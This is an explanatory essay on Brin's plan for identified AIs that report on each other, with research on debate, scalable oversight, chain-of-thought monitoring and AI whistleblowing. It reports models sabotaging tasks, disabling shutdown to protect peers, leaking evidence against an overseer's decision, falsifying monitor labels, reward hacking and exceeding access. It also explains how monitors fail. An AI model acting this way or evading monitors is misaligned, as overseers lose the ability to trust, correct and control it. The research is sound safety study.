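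Their most original point is that misaligned AIs would have the strongest motive to collude when people were relying on them most. Some developers hope to use AIs to work out how to make a superintelligence that reliably serves people. If that succeeded, any misaligned AI helping with the work would lose its last chance to take the world's resources for itself. In terms of Shulman's condition, the value of continued cooperation would collapse just as the work neared completion. Shulman's remedy would be to promise the AIs a worthwhile share afterwards, but the AIs would need some reason to believe the promise.

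Mohseni reaches a related result without assuming any secret deal. In a second model, aligned AIs leave some of their resources for people and misaligned ones keep everything, so the misaligned ones grow faster unless monitors catch and penalise them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that aligned AIs leave 20% of their resources for people, and that monitors catch a misaligned AI half the time and take 80% of its resources. The expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, which is more than the 20% the AI saves, so misaligned AIs die out.

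But if the monitors come from the same population of AIs, a growing number of them will be misaligned and catch nobody. Once half the population is misaligned, the chance of detection falls to 25% and the expected penalty to 20%. Beyond that point, misaligned AIs do better than aligned ones and take over. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population they watch. This is hard to combine with Brin's plan, in which AIs check one another because people no longer can.

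### Brin's later case for rivalry

Brin still expected rivalry to be the best safeguard. In a January blog post, Brin (2026) considered whether powerful AIs might choose reciprocal accountability for themselves. He noted that some human leaders, such as George Washington and Pericles, had favoured flatter, more competitive systems over monopolising power. He conceded that such societies may be less stable than hierarchical ones, but thought they were far more creative and that AIs might want that advantage.

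Brin thinks the deciding factor could be the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a universe with so much room for them. He imagines AIs concluding that most civilisations fell under a single power, stopped questioning it and stagnated. To avoid the same fate, the AIs would create minds varied enough to hold each other accountable. He admits that this would be an "inconvenience" for an AI that already held all the power.

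This gives AIs a motive that doesn't depend on kindness, as Hall's reply also tried to do. But the motive is weak. The sky may be empty because life is rare, and an AI would care about stagnation only if it got in the way of what the AI wanted. The motive also doesn't address point 34, since AIs could get all the variety they needed from each other. Brin wants them to include people too, "to whatever extent we are capable", but he gives them little reason to do so if people can no longer keep up.

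## Brin's plan for registered AIs that report on each other

Brin has also tried to work out how AIs could check each other in practice. His 2009 post proposed giving AIs a stake in civilisation if they joined in its mutual criticism, but it gave few details. He added some in two 2016 essays and published a full plan, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, in WIRED in 2023. His book *AiLIEN MINDS* followed in March 2026.

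In *Preparing for our Posthuman Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Brin (2016) argues that teaching ethics to AIs won't be enough. He thinks thousands of years of priests preaching good behaviour slightly improved decent people but didn't affect the worst ones. The robots in Isaac Asimov's novels have built-in laws against harming people, but they eventually become clever enough to reinterpret those laws, as lawyers do. In his other 2016 essay, Brin concludes that the answer to dangerous AI is more AIs, as long as they are independent and roughly equal, and have incentives to hold each other accountable. He admits this is "a difficult situation to set up".

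In the 2016 essays, Brin also expects competing AIs to want human allies, because people have resources that could give one AI an advantage over its rivals. AIs that treat people well should then do better than those that don't. This is a more practical reason for AIs to include people than the Fermi paradox, but it holds only while people have something to offer. Cooperation in Mohseni's model has the same limit.

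Brin does not think a pause is a realistic alternative. Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt adapted from the book, discusses the 1975 moratorium on some kinds of genetic engineering. Brin thinks the moratorium worked because the laboratories were few, well known and willing to stop, and he argues that none of this is true of AI developers.

### Three formats Brin rejects

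According to Brin's WIRED essay, most experts assume that AI will take one of three forms, and some assume all three at once without noticing the contradiction.

| Format | What happens | Brin's historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| **A few owners** | Large companies and governments keep control of the AIs they build | Feudalism |
| **Unlimited copying** | AIs spread copies of themselves through every network | Chaos |
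| **One merged mind** | AIs combine into a single dominant entity | Despotism |

Brin thinks all three end badly. He borrows an argument from Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, that nobody could sensibly give such AIs the vote. An AI under a bank's control would presumably vote as the bank wished, and one that could copy itself could cast any number of votes.

The historical parallels are loose and don't show that each format must fail. The first format also describes the AI industry of 2026 fairly well, and that industry already has strong rivals. Brin conceded part of this in 2024, while discussing his plan with Goertzel on the Mindplex podcast. He credited "moderate competition" between companies such as OpenAI and Google with producing today's AIs, but added that feudal lords had also restrained each other, though not enough. The first format's main weakness as a safeguard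 is that each AI answers to its owner, so it will expose a rival's misconduct only when the owner wants it to.

### How the plan would work

Brin's alternative is individuation, which would make each advanced AI a distinct, identifiable entity that others can hold responsible. He wants these AIs to be roughly equal in strength. In a 2023 interview on the podcast If/When, he said that having one chatbot check another isn't enough, because a program with no sense of itself as an individual has no motive to champion people. He called for research on how to put "cell walls" around AIs so that each would see its interests as separate from its competitors'.

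Each AI would also have a registered name, which would let it build a reputation. But Brin expects AIs to learn to forge any identity that consists only of a code. He considers recording the names on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter, but worries that AIs will advance beyond the theories that make it seem secure.

He therefore proposes that every AI above some level of ability keep a "Soul Kernel" in a specific piece of computer memory at a known location. The rest of the AI could run anywhere. Brin compares the kernel to the driver's licence in a person's wallet. A customer or a rival AI could query, or "ping", the kernel to confirm that a registered AI was doing the work. Weaker AIs would not need kernels if a stronger AI with one vouched for them.

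Registered AIs would compete for rewards, especially for exposing one another's misconduct. The WIRED essay suggests rewarding them with memory, processing power and access to physical resources. In the If/When interview, Brin imagined an AI that earns a quadrillion clock cycles on a supercomputer for uncovering a plot against humanity, and happily spends them looking for more plotters. The actual reward would have to be larger, since a single three-gigahertz processor core runs a quadrillion cycles in about four days.

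Finally, people, institutions and friendly AIs would refuse to do business with any AI that didn't verify its identity. An AI could lose its kernel through a legal process, or because the owner of the computer disowned it. To avoid becoming an outlaw, it would then have to find another host that the public trusted, or offer a revised version of itself that seemed likely to behave better.

In 2023, Brin hoped that refusal to deal with unregistered AIs would spread faster than legislation. He has since moved closer to regulation. Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026) summarises an interview in which he called for mandatory digital licences for all AI agents, which are AI systems that act on someone's behalf. He still thinks controls need to come with rewards. In a blog update to the book *AIlien Minds*, Brin (2026) warns that isolating AIs gives them an incentive to escape, and that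 any that do escape will be the ancestors of later AIs.

### What Brin leaves undefined

The biggest gap in Brin's plan is how accusations would be judged. Somebody has to decide whether an accusation is true before an AI loses its kernel or its accuser collects a reward. The whole plan depends on these procedures, but in the WIRED essay Brin declines to "define the courtroom or cop procedures for cybernetic immortals". By the time people need AIs to catch other AIs, human judges may not be able to follow the evidence, and if AIs act as the judges, somebody will have to hold them accountable too.

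The book may partly fill this gap. *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is* (Brin, 2026) includes an account of the book by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which Brin called accurate. The account describes "disputation arenas" like the online one that Brin proposed in 2000, but for testing AI systems and proposals for governing them. A clear victory, a compromise or a productive stalemate would all count as useful results. But a court deciding whether an accused AI keeps its kernel can't end in stalemate.

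Brin deliberately leaves misconduct undefined so that the definition can change with the times. This avoids having to foresee every kind of bad behaviour, but it means an AI can't always predict whether a report will earn a reward. He also doesn't say who would pay for the rewards or how anyone would keep the AIs equal. The rewards make equality harder to maintain because they consist of computing power, which an AI that was especially good at reporting others could use to become stronger than the rest.

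Brin accepts that someone must make the rules. In his January 2026 blog post *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that competitive systems quickly collapse without regulation. He hopes AIs will create "just barely enough overmind" to supervise their competition. An overmind strong enough to discipline every AI would raise the same problem as the AGI Nanny.

### When reporting pays

Here is an illustration of the reward problem, with invented numbers. An AI suspects a rival of misconduct. It earns 10 units of computing for a true report, loses 40 for a false one and gets nothing for staying silent. If *p* is its confidence that the rival is guilty, reporting pays when

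10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) > 0, so *p* > 40 ÷ (10 + 40) = 0.8.

An AI that is 75% sure will therefore say nothing, although its rival is probably guilty. A smaller penalty would make it report at lower confidence, but would also produce more false accusations. Suppose the AI examines 1,000 suspicious cases, and its confidence that the rival is guilty is spread evenly from 0% to 100%. If it is right as often as it expects to be, the rival is guilty in 500 of the cases.

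| Penalty for a false report | Confidence needed | True reports | False reports | Guilty rivals not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 180 | 20 | 320 |
| 20 | 67% | 278 | 56 | 222 |
| 10 | 50% | 375 | 125 | 125 |
| 5 | 33% | 444 | 222 | 56 |
| 0 | any | 500 | 500 | 0 |

With the original penalty, the AI reports fewer than two in five guilty rivals. If the penalty is removed, it reports all of them, but only because it reports every case it looks at, so a court can't use the reports to tell the guilty from the innocent. The best penalty depends on the offence. Missing a plot to seize power is far worse than wasting an investigation, so a low penalty makes sense for suspicions of that kind, provided the court can handle the number of reports.

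The example so far assumes that the court makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it rejects every false report but upholds only 80% of the true ones, because the evidence is hard to follow. Even for an AI that was certain of its rival's guilt, the expected gain of 0.8 × 10 = 8 would then be cancelled by the expected loss of 0.2 × 40 = 8. With the original reward and penalty, no AI could expect to gain by reporting, so Brin would need to design the courts along with the rewards.

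The guilty AI could also bribe its rival to stay silent. If it offered 5 units, the rival would gain by reporting only above 90% confidence, and if it offered 10, the rival would never gain by reporting. An AI about to seize enormous resources could promise much more. Brin's best answer is that there would be many possible informers. The guilty AI would have to bribe every rival that might find out, so each additional independent rival would increase the total it had to offer.

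### Copies, forgeries and owners

A kernel gives an AI an address, but it doesn't settle what counts as one AI. Duncan Cairncross, a reader of Brin's blog, commented on the May update that humans run on individual hardware, and that he couldn't see what would make an AI an individual without its own hardware. A company could also replace the model behind a registered name without moving the kernel, and it would then be unclear whether the new model should be held accountable for what the old one did.

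Copying makes this worse. On the Mindplex podcast, Goertzel pointed out that a very rich AI could build a factory and mass-produce clones, each a separate physical object that might claim a vote. Brin agreed that the problem was important. He said people should keep control of electricity, chips and processing time for another 20 to 30 years, which would give them bargaining power while they worked things out. Goertzel replied that there is no unified "us" to exercise that control, since groups of people are trying to kill each other.

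An AI could also exploit the rewards by registering a copy of itself, having the copy misbehave harmlessly and then reporting it. In the example above, each report would earn 10 units, so this would be worth doing whenever registering and losing a copy cost less than that.

Many registered names could also share the same weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a paper on identity for AI agents, gives the example of two agents from the same release. Their weights produce the same hash, a short code computed from a file, so the hash identifies the model but not the agent. A registry that published these hashes would expose identical copies. But a tiny change to the weights produces a completely different hash, so two nearly identical AIs could look unrelated.

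Forgery is partly a solved problem. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, distinguish three attacks on an AI's ID, and suggest a defence against each:

- An attacker alters the ID on its way to the recipient. The encryption that already protects most internet traffic guards against this.
- An attacker invents an ID and pretends that a trusted organisation issued it. A digital signature exposes the fake.
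- An attacker attaches a genuine ID to a different AI. To prevent this, the issuer has to bind the ID to each thing the AI produces.

Brin's ping seems most vulnerable to the third attack. A registered AI could lend its identity to an unregistered one by answering pings while the other did the work. Chan and colleagues note that the lender would risk its reputation, which may discourage this but won't always prevent it.

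A distant customer also needs cryptography to know that a reply came from the right chip. If AIs could break the mathematics that protects a blockchain, they might also forge the ping. The advantage of hardware is that people can find it and switch it off. On Mindplex, Brin said that if an AI went rogue, he wanted to know where its chip was. Goertzel objected for that reason, saying he would much prefer an identity secured by cryptography to one that the US Army could take over whenever it wanted.

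Rewards would make forgery more tempting, because an AI could commit an offence under a rival's name, report the rival and collect the reward. Chan and colleagues warn that people who trust an unreliable ID system may accuse innocent users, and recommend that investigators never treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

The hardest problem in Brin's plan is ownership, because whoever owns the computer can disown the AI, which then loses its kernel. A company that hosts its own AIs could threaten to disown any that exposed its misconduct, or train them not to expose it. Those AIs could still usefully report on other companies' AIs, but this is close to the first format that Brin rejects. Protecting an AI that informs on its owner would require a host independent of the builder and a way for the AI to send reports that the builder couldn't block.

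### Goertzel's objections

Goertzel liked the plan and thought it would work among AGIs, but he doubted that they would choose it or that it was the only approach that could work. Ten thousand AIs of similar power could fuse into one mind, which ten thousand people can't do, so the plan would work only if most of the AIs wanted to stay separate. He thought merging could appeal to them because it would use computing power more efficiently and might give them a new feeling of togetherness.

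On Mindplex, Brin answered the AIs directly, in case they were watching. He told them that ecosystems dominated by one species are unhealthy, as are societies dominated by one ruler, and that a merged mind would have nobody to criticise its delusions. An AI that knows it makes mistakes therefore has a good reason to want rivals. But it can want criticism without wanting to give up power, just as a king can hire advisers. In his January 2026 post, Brin concedes that AIs could split into separate units whenever they wished, but might struggle to keep those units sincerely competing.

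Goertzel also doubted that engineered minds would need rivals to correct them. He argued that people delude themselves because of the way evolution shaped their motives, and that an AI that designed itself might be free of this and reach a balanced view of itself by some other method. Brin accepted that other methods might exist but said he would want other AIs to criticise them. That is his best reply, because an AI that has lost touch with reality might be as sure of its judgement as a sane one. He also argued that reciprocal accountability is the only thing that has ever worked among people, but this doesn't answer Goertzel, who was asking whether lessons from people apply to AIs.

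Goertzel and Brin came closest to agreeing on when the plan would matter. Goertzel thought mutual accountability would be "incredibly important" just after AIs reached human level, when they would still be allied with groups of people who had their own money and interests. Without it, he expected the world to fall quickly into one of Brin's three bad formats. He was much less sure that separate individuals would still make sense after superintelligence, but Brin wants the plan most for that later period, when human regulators can no longer keep up.

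Even before then, a registry couldn't show whether AIs had merged in practice, because two AIs could keep separate names and kernels while sharing every plan. Brin allowed for AIs that were "cryptically cooperating deep under the surface", but thought that refusing to deal with unidentified AIs would still put schemers at a disadvantage. That refusal would disadvantage only unregistered schemers.

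### Identifiers for today's agents

Researchers and standards bodies have been working on the less ambitious problem of identifying AI agents that already exist. Chan and colleagues propose giving an ID to each instance of an AI, which is roughly one user's chat session. The ID would link to information such as safety documents, past incidents, and any instances that created this one or that it created.

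One of their examples is a user who tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps through different companies, and each gives its ID to the telephone service. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from a sub-agent to the original agent and then to the user. The police might be able to find the user without IDs by tracing internet addresses, but the IDs would save time. The IDs wouldn't help if the user ran the agents privately and the telephone service didn't ask for IDs.

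The ID in this example leads to a person whom a court can punish. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) similarly suggests using identifiers to connect an action to the agent's user, its developer and the organisation that runs it. Brin wants the AI itself to have a reputation it can lose, which makes sense only if the AI lasts longer than a chat session and cares about its future. Identifiers could also let people stop or restrict the particular agent causing harm, a use listed in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) that would suit both approaches.

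Brin hopes that refusing to deal with unregistered AIs could become normal without a law, and there is a precedent. Chan and colleagues describe how secure web connections became normal without a central authority enforcing them, after browsers began warning users about insecure sites and search engines also encouraged the change. But browsers lose little by warning users, whereas a company that turned away a cheap, capable, unregistered AI could lose business to one that didn't. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where AIs handle large payments or contact people. They think services should still admit AIs without IDs, but Brin's plan would deny unregistered AIs that access.

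Refusing to do business with an AI also can't stop it from taking what it needs. In the May update, Brin describes an agent connected with the Chinese company Alibaba that diverted computing power from its own training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do this or agreed to do business with it.

Goertzel saw no technical obstacle to an ID system, and noted that financial companies already have to verify their customers' identities. He thought adoption would be much harder, partly because countries that distrust each other may not accept each other's IDs. About seven years before the Mindplex conversation, he and a colleague had urged people at Interpol to have every camera mark its images as genuine, to guard against convincing fakes. No such system had been introduced by the time of the conversation, even though convincing fakes had appeared.

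By 2026, however, several organisations were building parts of such a system. The Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* comes closest to Brin's registered name. Its draft specification ties each agent to an internet domain name, a certificate and a public record, so that other agents can check its identity. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that the leading maker of AI chips has a platform with a feature a little like the kernel, optional hardware monitoring of an agent's identity and permissions.

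Governments were at an earlier stage. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports US intelligence official Doug Cossa as saying that American agencies had no unified way to establish an agent's identity. In October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series on the subject.

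An ID that makes an AI traceable can also expose the person using it. Chan and colleagues warn that governments could force companies to reveal who used a particular system. After an internet standards meeting, the digital identity specialist Heather Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why people want to identify agents at all, and what identifying them would mean for the people they act for. By Brin's reasoning, those people should be able to watch whoever runs the registry.

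## Whether AIs detect and report misconduct by other AIs

Brin's plan assumes that AIs can catch each other's misconduct and will report it. He expects people to be too slow to catch it themselves. Five years before he published the plan, three researchers at OpenAI proposed a way for AIs to expose each other's lies while a weaker judge, such as a person, decides the verdict.

### Two debaters and a weaker judge

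*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a debate in which two AIs answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. One AI can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend every step of a false argument, while an opponent only has to find one step that the judge can see is wrong. Suppose an AI claims that there are 78,600 prime numbers below a million. The true figure is 78,498, but the judge can't count them all. The opponent asks how many there are in each half of the range. Because the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, so the opponent picks that half and asks again. After about 20 rounds only one number is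 left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

This works only if the opponent knows which half is wrong, so it has to be about as capable as the liar. Most questions also don't divide so neatly. In one example from the paper, two AIs argue about where someone should go on holiday. One suggests Bali, the other objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that a faster service takes two weeks. A judge could check how long the service takes. But Irving and colleagues accept that two AIs can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the judge never sees the coin.

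In the first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate", a simple program had to identify handwritten digits from a few pixels. With six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two AIs competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Unlike real debaters, who can invent evidence, the AIs couldn't fake pixels.

### Newer debate experiments

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 human judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while reading a single AI's argument for one answer did not improve it. The judges chose between two answers, so even after a debate they were only slightly more accurate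 than chance (50%). Groups that combined their judgments by weighted voting reached 65.3%.

AI judges gained much less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though this could be due to chance. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn. Still, the results are some evidence against a plan in which AIs both make accusations and judge them.

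Human judges can also be misled. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), they favoured the debater that exploited a cognitive bias in 121 of 196 judgments (62%). Only two of the eight judges who looked for inconsistencies in the arguments sided with that debater, so they seemed harder to fool, but the sample is very small.

Debate may be more useful for training AIs than for settling questions. When a weaker AI grades a stronger one during training, the stronger one often learns to exploit the grader's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the grader. As training continued, the grader's marks rose while the share of correct solutions fell.

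They then added a critic, which earned a reward for convincing the grader that a solution was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near the peak instead of falling. An even weaker grader was easier to exploit, but an extra round of debate made up for this.

The critic also learned to cheat. In early experiments with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time because the grader was biased towards long arguments. Many of the solutions it criticised must have been correct, so it was winning with false accusations. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain real errors. Brin's rewards for exposing misconduct could likewise teach AIs to make accusations that sound convincing whether or not they are true.

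### When the checker is less capable

A critic can compensate for a weak judge only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed and criticised answers, and the weaker one judged them.

Criticism helped in three of the five pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. These judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, without rejecting many more right ones. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, so a long exchange of rebuttals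 may be unnecessary. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but it makes sense that checking would matter, because a judge who takes objections on trust is only as reliable as the critic.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the capability gap affects checking. They had models play four games in which a checker, called the Guard, tries to stop an opponent called the Houdini. Each model gets one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini, using the Elo system from chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

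1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400)),

where the gap is the Houdini's score minus the Guard's. Equal scores give the Guard a 50% chance. If it is 200 points behind, its chance is 24%, and if it is 400 behind, its chance is 9%.

A model's lead in general ability doesn't always give it the same lead in a particular game, so Engels and colleagues fitted separate curves for each game. They also considered chains of oversight, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. The table gives their estimates of how often such oversight would succeed if the AI at the top were 400 points ahead of the first checker in general ability.

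| Game | What the checker has to do | Estimated success | Effect of greater general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mafia** | Find the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% | Both sides improve, checkers faster |
| **Debate** | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% | Judges improve, debaters don't |
| **Backdoor Code** | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% | Both sides improve, planters faster |
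| **Wargames** | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% | Checkers improve, escapers barely change |

The wide range suggests the type of check matters as much as the size of the gap. In Backdoor Code, the smarter models wrote more hidden faults that worked but didn't hide them any better, so the results are less alarming than they look. The estimates come from fitted curves, and the general scores come from a ranking of chatbots that partly reflects which answers people like. In Wargames, another AI decided whether the escape had succeeded, and describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out.

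A hypothetical example shows when a chain of checks is worth using. Suppose that skill in a game rises in step with general ability, and that the rules give the checker a 400-point head start. The checker would succeed half the time against an AI 400 points stronger. If it instead checked an AI halfway between them, and that AI checked the stronger one, each check would succeed 76% of the time and both would succeed 58% of the time. But a chain of four checks would succeed only 52% of the time, since every extra check is another chance to fail. Without the head start, a single check would succeed 9% of the time and a chain of two 6%. A failure partway through the chain would also be worse than an ordinary mistake, because a dishonest AI would then become the next checker.

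*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors and found that they fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best accuracy possible with the information they had. More capable models did not clearly do better, although a test of only nine models could detect only a large difference. A 20-line program could achieve the best possible score, and the models themselves were almost perfect once the researchers told them what to compare. The models mainly failed to identify what to look for, and a faster or more capable rival might fail in the same way.

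A real case from 2026 supports Brin's point about speed, which none of these experiments tests. Anthropic used an AI-driven search to scan roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. At ten minutes a transcript, one person would have needed almost twelve working years to read them all.

The search, which AI made possible, found three incidents, and Anthropic disclosed them on July 30. But it missed a set of transcripts. Preparing material for METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, led Anthropic to find a fourth incident there in August.

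### Reading another AI's mind

Several early proposals would let AIs inspect each other's thinking as well as their actions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of debate in which each AI can examine the other's internals and win by presenting evidence of troubling reasoning. Goertzel and Pitt wanted AGIs to have a similar ability.

AIs can detect some misconduct by other AIs because today's models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommended that developers use automated monitors to read this text. The paper argues that a model can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence, so for longer reasoning it must use the text as a kind of memory, which people can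 usually read. Models planning to exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

A weaker model can sometimes catch a stronger one misbehaving by monitoring it. In tests reported in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and told it to complete both without arousing suspicion. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, acted as the monitor. Opus 4 never completed the side task undetected when the monitor could read its reasoning, but did so 19% of the time when its reasoning was hidden. Sonnet 3.7, tested under the same monitor, succeeded 12% of the time with its reasoning visible and 25% with it hidden. However, Opus 4 was not very good at this kind of sabotage and often discussed its secret task openly even when told not to.

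Korbak and colleagues warn that monitors may lose the ability to catch misconduct by reading a model's written reasoning. If developers train that reasoning to look good, the model may stop revealing what it intends to do. New designs might let models reason in internal numerical states instead of text. Some dangerous actions may also be easy enough to need no written reasoning.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that recent models have become better at reasoning without writing it down, and that this is already casting doubt on monitoring that relies on written reasoning. It also shows that training can make a model's written reasoning more useful to a monitor, but leaves open how well the improvement would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor.

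Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend publishing an AI's reasoning, though Brin would presumably want everyone to be able to read it. Public access would let users report problems, but it could also pressure developers to make the reasoning look safe, which might make it less honest. If developers keep the reasoning private, though, their competitors' AIs can't check it.

The alternative is interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal calculations. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues thought this field needed further breakthroughs before it could provide reliable tools for overseeing AI agents. Researchers were still working to preserve written reasoning in October 2026, which suggests that interpretability couldn't yet replace it. AIs therefore can't yet inspect each other as thoroughly as Goertzel and Pitt hoped.

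### Whether models report wrongdoing

An AI that discovers misconduct may not report it. The first widely noticed evidence that models might do so involved misconduct by people. Anthropic's Opus 4 system card describes a test in which the model worked for a simulated drug company and found plans to hide 55 serious adverse events from regulators. Without asking anyone, it emailed American health officials and copied in a news organisation.

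Claude Opus 4 had been instructed to act boldly in service of its values. Anthropic saw similar but milder behaviour with subtler instructions. A separate review of 414 test conversations found 58 in which Opus 4 took a surprising, high-impact action without direct prompting, compared with 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. Not all of these actions were whistleblowing. Anthropic warned that the behaviour could misfire if a user gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

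A later test came closer to Brin's idea, because it involved a dangerous AI and the company building it. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes several cases of models misbehaving in simulated workplaces. In one, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that a forthcoming Claude model had failed a safety test. It reported this to a simulated Dario Amodei, who decided to release the model anyway.

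Claude told him that it respected his decision. It then tried to alert outside researchers, and when that failed, it gave the evidence to a junior employee and helped her leak it. An AI would have to act this way to hold its own builder to account. But Lynch, the lead researcher, called this behavior "AI out of control" and asked who would be accountable for what Claude had done. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that researchers can design such scenarios to produce a particular result. Even so, the case shows that an AI that exposes its builder's misconduct can look to the builder as if it has escaped control.

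The summary of the same study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists four case studies, including "falsifying AI-monitoring labels", which would make an AI useless as a monitor.

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AIs report each other. The researchers gave 1,260 AI agents, running on seven different models, programming tasks in which one test contradicted the instructions, so an honest solution couldn't pass every test. Each agent worked with a scripted teammate. In a third of the teams, the teammate said that it had cheated to pass and that everyone did. The agents then wrote final reports to their users.

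| Model | Cheated when the teammate stayed silent | Reported the teammate's cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | 0% | 90–97% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5.5** | 0% | 87% |
| **Five models from other companies** | 78–100% | 0–20% |

The ranges in the last column also cover teams that expected a human auditor to read their chat. Agents that expected an auditor reported the cheat only slightly more often than the others (31% compared with 29%). GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five other models, never read the confession, so its failure to report doesn't show that it was unwilling to.

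The two Claude models reported the cheater without any reward, so Brin's incentives may not always be necessary. But the models that reported others were also the ones that never cheated. A population of mostly the other models would have had a lot of misconduct and very little reporting. The experiment also made detection easy, since the cheater confessed, and reporting seemed to harm no one.

Misconduct also spread when others could see it. After the confession, cheating by the DeepSeek model rose from 78% to 98%, and some agents described cheating as the team's normal practice. When the teammate instead announced that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, DeepSeek's cheating fell to 45%. Exposing an offence to a group of AIs could therefore encourage others to copy it, unless they also see the offender punished or see a better example.

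Training may explain some of the difference between models, although the experiment didn't test this. Anthropic's guidance for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to report other AIs' unsafe behaviour to appropriate people if asked, and not to help other AIs misbehave. Anthropic also prefers that Claude raise concerns rather than take drastic independent action, so leaking documents would normally go too far. A company can therefore train its AIs to report misconduct, but it also chooses who receives the reports.

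Models may be less willing to report when the other AI has something to lose. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that every model tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes acted to protect another model, although nobody had given it that goal. Their methods included making deliberate errors and disabling shutdown processes. In Brin's plan, an AI could lose its kernel after a successful accusation, so these findings may be better evidence about his plan than a report of cheating on a programming test.

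An AI that is willing to report misconduct needs somewhere to report it. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a procedure for an AI to report on the company that made it. The AI would normally report first to the company's compliance staff, then to an independent auditor and finally to a regulator, though it could skip the first step in an emergency. Investigators would check each claim. The procedure would hide the AI's identity from everyone except the investigators and log every attempt to look it up.

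This supplies some of the court procedure that Brin left out, but the anonymity is hard to reconcile with his hope that AIs would build public reputations by exposing one another. Slavkovik and colleagues think AIs reporting on other AIs is the hardest case to justify, because it isn't clear how much one AI learns about another's behaviour.

### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate checker can produce mostly false accusations if misconduct is rare. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that one case in 1,000 involves misconduct, and that a monitor catches 90% of these but also raises an alarm in 1% of innocent cases. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 are guilty, and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also raises false alarms in 1% of the 99,900 innocent cases, or 999 of them. The share of alarms that are true is

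90 ÷ (90 + 999) ≈ 8%.

There are about eleven false alarms for every true one. The next table keeps the 90% detection rate and changes the other two figures.

| Cases involving misconduct | True alarms, with 1% false alarms | True alarms, with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% |

A false-alarm rate of 1% is not unusually high. Anthropic, for example, set the monitor in its sabotage test to flag about 1% of harmless transcripts. If the threat of exposure deterred misconduct, an even larger share of alarms would be false, because there would be less misconduct to detect and false alarms would stay about as common.

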